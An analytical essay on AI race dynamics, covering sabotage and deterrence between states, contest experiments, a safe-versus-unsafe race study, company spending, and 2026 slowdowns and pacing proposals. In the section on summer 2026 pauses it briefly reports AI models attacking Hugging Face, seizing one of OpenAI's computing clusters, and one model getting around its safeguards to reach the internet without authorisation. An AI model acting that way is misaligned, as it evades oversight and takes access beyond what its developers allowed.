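Noticing a bid for dominance may be the hardest part of sabotaging it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. A rival may be able to see a data centre but not tell whether it is training a commercial product or a system meant to secure dominance. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that this kind of ambiguity is the main source of danger, because states may misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. Hendrycks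 and colleagues expect espionage to reveal a good deal, and they favour inspections that would make attacks on harmless projects less likely. Their reply is reasonable for a huge project at a company with thousands of employees, but weaker if a better algorithm lets a small project make the decisive advance.

A state can also protect its data centres by hiding, hardening or dispersing them, which Karl Mueller discusses in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. In the Cold War example, dispersing Soviet missiles made them much more expensive to destroy before launch. Suppose that one large data centre costs 10 and that disabling it costs 0.5, a ratio of 20. If the owner splits it into five at a total cost of 12, and a rival must disable all five at 0.5 each, the ratio falls to 4.8, but the attacker still has the cheaper task. Hendrycks and colleagues respond to the objection that states could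 harden their data centres by arguing that burying them would take years and cost far more than building them above ground. If so, the threat of sabotage slows the race even when nobody carries it out, because the owner spends money and time on protection that it could have spent on chips.

The biggest drawback of sabotage for the attacker is the risk of retaliation, and much of the harm would fall on the general population. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a ladder of escalation that starts with cyberattacks and ends with the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the steps clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. But the lower steps depend on secrecy, and Mueller notes that covert attacks are difficult to attribute, which makes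 it hard to deter them by threatening punishment. Secrecy also makes sabotage less effective as a warning, because a state that thinks its project failed by accident has no reason to abandon the next one.

If winning is worth less, a bid is less attractive, but a rival's threat to attack is also less credible. James Fearon argues in the collection that AGI is unlikely to let a country disarm a nuclear-armed rival or defend itself perfectly against one, which would lower the value of winning. At a value of 20 instead of 100, the bid stops being worthwhile once s is above 50 per cent, so even the imperfect threat above deters it. But the rival then has less to fear from losing and less reason to risk a war by attacking. If losing would do it 100 units of harm and an attack has a 90 per cent chance of working, it should accept expected harm of up to 90 units from retaliation. If losing would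 do it only 20 units of harm, it should accept no more than 18. Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a state might attack to prevent a danger that doesn't exist.

At worst, a threat provokes the attack or the race it was supposed to prevent. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that an American bid for decisive superiority could lead China to obstruct it, launch a matching project or, in an extreme case, strike first. Mateusz also finds little evidence that China was seeking world domination through AI. A country that fears such a bid could therefore provoke one by threatening to sabotage projects that were never meant to achieve decisive superiority.

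Whether the threat of sabotage slows the target depends on what triggers an attack. Suppose rivals try to sabotage any large project and have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding each month. A two-year project then has a 29 per cent chance of finishing, compared with 54 per cent for a one-year project. The target should therefore hurry, and has a reason to cut safety work that would add months. If rivals attack only projects that cross an agreed line, a state can avoid sabotage by staying below it. The threat then slows the race, but only if rivals can tell when someone has crossed the line, which requires much of the same monitoring as a verified slowdown.

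## How people and AI companies respond to rivals

In the models so far, competitors are assumed to work out their best responses and act on them. Researchers can test this assumption by having volunteers compete for small sums. AI companies' actual behavior is more relevant but harder to interpret, because nobody can rerun a race without the rival to see what changes.

### How people spend in contests

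In Tullock's contest with r = 1, people usually spend far more than the theory predicts. Sheremeta's *Experimental Research on Contests* (2018) reports that average effort across 30 experiments was 72 per cent above the prediction. In one of his own experiments, almost 80 per cent of participants spent more than they should have.

Overspending on this scale can use up the whole profit. If two equal players compete for a prize of 100 and each spends 72 per cent more than the predicted 25, each player's expected profit falls from 25 to 7. With three players, the same percentage excess raises their combined spending to about 115, so they lose money on average. Sheremeta cites several experiments in which average payoffs were negative.

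Some participants seem to enjoy winning for its own sake, since those who spent money in a contest with no prize also spent more than others when there was one. Others make mistakes, act on impulse, or care more about beating the other player than about their own earnings. A company has accountants and a board to catch mistakes, but its executives may enjoy winning too. Teams in these experiments overspend more than individuals, perhaps because members feel loyal to their team and hostile to the other.

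Contest theory is better at predicting the direction of changes in effort. Total effort rises with the size of the prize and the number of contestants, and weaker players cut back against stronger ones, as the theory of these contests predicts. The theory is less accurate when one player moves first. The second player often tries to even up the chances of winning instead of maximising its expected earnings, so the first doesn't always get the advantage the theory predicts. A developer that insists on matching every model a rival releases, whatever the cost, would be making a similar choice.

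Races with several stages give mixed results. Contrary to the model of Harris and Vickers, leaders in Daniel Zizzo's laboratory experiment invested no more than followers unless the follower was far behind, and followers did not drop out as the gap widened. Tied players invested more near the finish, but investment generally rose as players progressed, so the closeness of the rival may not have been the reason.

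Kassab and Xie got results closer to the theory. Tied players made the most effort, leaders made less and followers made the least. Players also invested more in the round after they received a spillover. Spillovers discouraged research in the earlier example of free copying, but expecting a rival to copy one's knowledge is different from receiving a rival's.

### An experiment with safe and unsafe development

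Unlike those experiments, the one Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han report in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* let players trade safety for speed. The paper analyses the choices of 338 people recruited online, each playing a company in a race against one other company. In every round, both players chose between a Safe move of one step forward and an Unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

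The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned a little each round. If only one played Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. A player who won or tied then risked a setback that wiped out their earnings from the race. The risk rose in proportion to the share of their moves that were Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Players could see each other's past moves, progress and accumulated risk.

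Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected less Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but from the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. They also expected people who took bigger gambles in a separate task to play Unsafe more often, but found no detectable difference between them and more cautious players.

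The payoffs may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59. A player who plays Unsafe once wins outright, with an expected payoff of 99 if the maximum risk is 90 per cent, 103 if it is 60 and 109 if it is 10. The first Unsafe move adds only a ninth of the maximum risk, so it raises the expected payoff by at least 40 in every group.

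After seeing the first results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent. This group played Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, which was significantly different statistically from the other groups in a simple comparison but not after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up more than two-thirds of the added group but less than a quarter of the 60 per cent group.

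In analyses that the researchers had not planned, a player was more likely to choose Unsafe if its rival had just done so. In one version, the rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds by about 2.4, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of playing Unsafe to about 70 per cent. In the registered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless throughout, the odds rose only 1.3-fold when the player's own last move was Safe, and the result fell just short of statistical significance. Part of the larger effect may therefore reflect reckless pairs rather than players reacting to each other.

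The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the experiment's title suggests. The fullest version of the analysis implies the following changes in the odds of an Unsafe move for each extra step a player is ahead.

| Moves in the previous round | Change in the odds of playing Unsafe, per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −7% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
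| Both Unsafe | +23% |

Being ahead goes with more caution only among players whose own last move was Safe. The first figure is barely significant, and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. The positive figures don't prove that a lead makes people reckless, because Unsafe moves are faster and people who prefer them tend to end up ahead. This could also hide a real fear of falling behind.

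The experiment can't show how much competition itself increases Unsafe play, because all the groups faced a rival and the same prize, and no group developed the technology alone. An Unsafe player could lose only its own earnings, and a player who lost the race faced no setback, so the experiment doesn't cover harm to others or a catastrophe that strikes both sides. People might be more careful if they could ruin others, or less careful if they expected to be ruined anyway. The stakes were also small, with a total bonus of at most £5. Players had two minutes per move, while an executive deciding whether to delay a model has months and answers to investors.

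### Is spending a response to rivals or to customers?

AI companies cite both customer demand and competition as reasons for their spending. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. In February 2025, Alphabet planned to spend about $75 billion on capital projects that year. It raised the plan to $85 billion in July and to between $91 billion and $93 billion in October, both times citing demand from cloud customers. In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, talking about the race to superintelligence, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being late was the greater risk.

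We can't tell from the totals which reason matters more. Anthropic's bill for compute and other infrastructure in the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times what it had been a year earlier, but it covers both serving customers and training new models. Suppose a company's compute spending rises from 10 to 30 while the use of its models doubles. The extra use explains 5 of the additional 20 if serving customers accounted for 5 of the original 10, and 9 if it accounted for 9. The rest could be a response to rivals, preparation for future customers, or a bet that better models will pay for themselves.

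The two motives also overlap, because a company whose rival has a better model may lose customers. Spending on training then both protects demand and answers the rival. The timing of spending does little to distinguish the motives, since a data centre that opens this year reflects decisions made before the rival's latest release. As with the military budgets that Richardson studied, two companies can also raise their spending together because both are responding to something else, such as cheap capital or a new training method that makes additional compute more useful.

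A joint slowdown would reveal more, because it would show how much companies spend when they don't have to keep up with rivals. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks slowing down would help the AI companies financially. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, he argues that each more capable model costs far more than the last, so investors would see a clearer path to profit if the companies stopped spending billions on an endless race. If he is right, a good part of what companies spend on training is a response to rivals.

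### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Two companies have written their response to rivals into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

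In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, makes a pause depend on Anthropic having a significant lead. This resembles the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

If every developer adopted OpenAI's clause, none would relax its usual requirements first, but if one careless developer did not adopt it, that developer could release all the others from theirs. Under Anthropic's clause, at most one developer at a time could be obliged to pause, since only one can have a significant lead, and in a close race none would be. Outsiders can also check more easily whether a rival has released a dangerous system than whether Anthropic considers itself well ahead.

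These clauses are evidence that the companies expect rivals to affect their caution, but not that rivals have already done so. A company might write such a clause to reassure investors and never use it, or relax its standards without invoking it.

### The pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters, which led OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier development. By 19 August, the whole frontier seemed to have slowed. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the slowdown to a Formula 1 race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. He noted that the companies had no formal agreement, although the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release and Demis Hassabis had proposed an industry body to test them.

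The companies may have slowed down for similar reasons rather than in response to each other. IFP reports that Anthropic also disclosed security incidents after July, similar to OpenAI's but less involved, so it would have had its own reasons for caution even if OpenAI had not slowed down. The prospect of government vetting also affected every company.

OpenAI paused again in September, stopping the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position. The timing makes it fairly clear that the incident prompted the pause. Competitive pressure would be most likely to affect how long the pause lasted, but the timing doesn't show whether OpenAI would have stopped for longer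 without rivals.

The pause seems not to have ruined OpenAI's competitive position. In November's run of flagship releases, OpenAI came last by only a week. However, developers train and test a flagship model for months before its release, so the timing partly reflects work done before the pause. A delay to training in September might not affect releases until 2027.

### Calls to pace the frontier

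Pressure to slow down also came from employees. In July, more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for pacing the frontier. Sam Altman agreed almost at once and Elon Musk expressed support, while President Trump was sceptical. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down.

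People who support "pacing" AI development may mean different things by it. IFP proposes that the government identify the kinds of automated research that are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Incentives would then push companies that cross a threshold to move staff and chips into safety research or serving customers. Under such a rule, AI could still improve much faster than it does today, whereas someone else who supports pacing could want frontier development to stop for a year.

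On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It also sets no limit on speed, so Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race. The cluster of releases in November fits that expectation, but it would probably have happened without the Accord, because much of the work was done before the signing.

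### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's reply

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, gives safety and security concerns as the reason. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay did not follow an accident. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment before training the next generation. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

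The delay sets the company back enough to be more credible than a speech. In Gan's main case, falling six weeks behind would lower the expected payoff of one of three developers by almost 4 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic was also training sensitive models on isolated clusters and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. But its smaller experiments continued, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time. Chips reserved for pretraining can also do other work during the delay.

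Anthropic was in a strong position when it announced the delay. Its latest model had topped an independent ranking earlier that month, and its stock market flotation on 19 November had raised $81.3 billion. Several of the race models predict that a company will slow down when it is ahead and well funded. Amodei's explanation, that the company wanted a higher standard of safety, would also account for the delay. The evidence would favour his explanation if Anthropic fell behind and still delayed, or if it extended the pause after January while a rival overtook it. Amodei has said that he will extend the pause if security has not improved enough.

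Anthropic also introduced an experimental rule that it will not use a new frontier model for capability research in the first 14 days after training it. Amodei wants a law to impose a longer wait of about 60 to 90 days at first on significantly stronger models. The effect of such a rule depends on how much the new model would speed up research. If it makes research g times as fast, waiting w days sets the company back by

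w(1 − 1/g)

days, because the work it does while waiting would have taken only w/g days with the new model.

| Research speed with the new model | Setback from a 14-day wait | Setback from a 60-day wait | Setback from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the old speed | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore slows the developer only a little while AI contributes modestly to research, and more if AI starts to drive it. Even with a tenfold speed-up, the 14-day version would set the developer back less than two weeks per model. A longer wait could also let a foreign rival use the model for research before its developer does, if the developer sells access before the wait is over.

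A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own plan. They want to limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence and to raise that limit as safety methods improve. Before moving up a level, a company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate, starting with whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. This resembles the rising safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. OpenAI suggests measuring a model's intelligence by how accurately it predicts text. Jakub Pachocki concedes that laboratories calculate this measure in different ways, which makes their models hard to compare. A rule based on this measure would be hard to enforce between rivals.

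The two plans also differ on enforcement. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments before each training run, independent audits, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. He also wants a regulator that can block dangerous releases. OpenAI doesn't say what role the government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It does want common standards, so that companies that take longer to test their systems don't lose out to faster competitors.

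### What the calls reveal about motives

A company could profit from a joint slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe. If two equal developers in Tullock's contest compete for a prize of 100 and agree to halve their effort, each keeps the same chance of winning, and its expected profit rises from 25 to 37.5. Executives would therefore have reason to propose a slowdown whether they were worried about safety or wanted more profit.

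This is also why competitors that privately agree to slow down might be breaking the law by forming a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A slowdown required by law would avoid the problem, but critics could accuse the leaders of writing rules to keep others out. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. Anthropic's critics had more to cite in October 2026, when a draft bill that the company was promoting in Congress became public and one of its main lobbyists promised to revise it. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less suspicious. He argues that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the public is paying close attention to AI and is wary of the industry.

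Investors' reactions are no clearer. Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, but a broker also began recommending the shares that day, and the company joined the MSCI stock indexes, which many funds follow. Any of the three could have moved the price, so the rise is only weak evidence that investors expected the delay to cost the company little or even to help it.

The behaviour of rivals during the delay could be more informative. In Gan's main case, rivals respond to a developer's restraint by slowing down too, but by less. In Grossman and Shapiro's race, both firms speed up when the follower catches up. To tell which is happening, outsiders would need to know when OpenAI and Google start their next training runs and what share of their compute goes to research. They would also need to know what each company had planned before Anthropic's announcement, because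 a run that starts in December may have been scheduled since summer.
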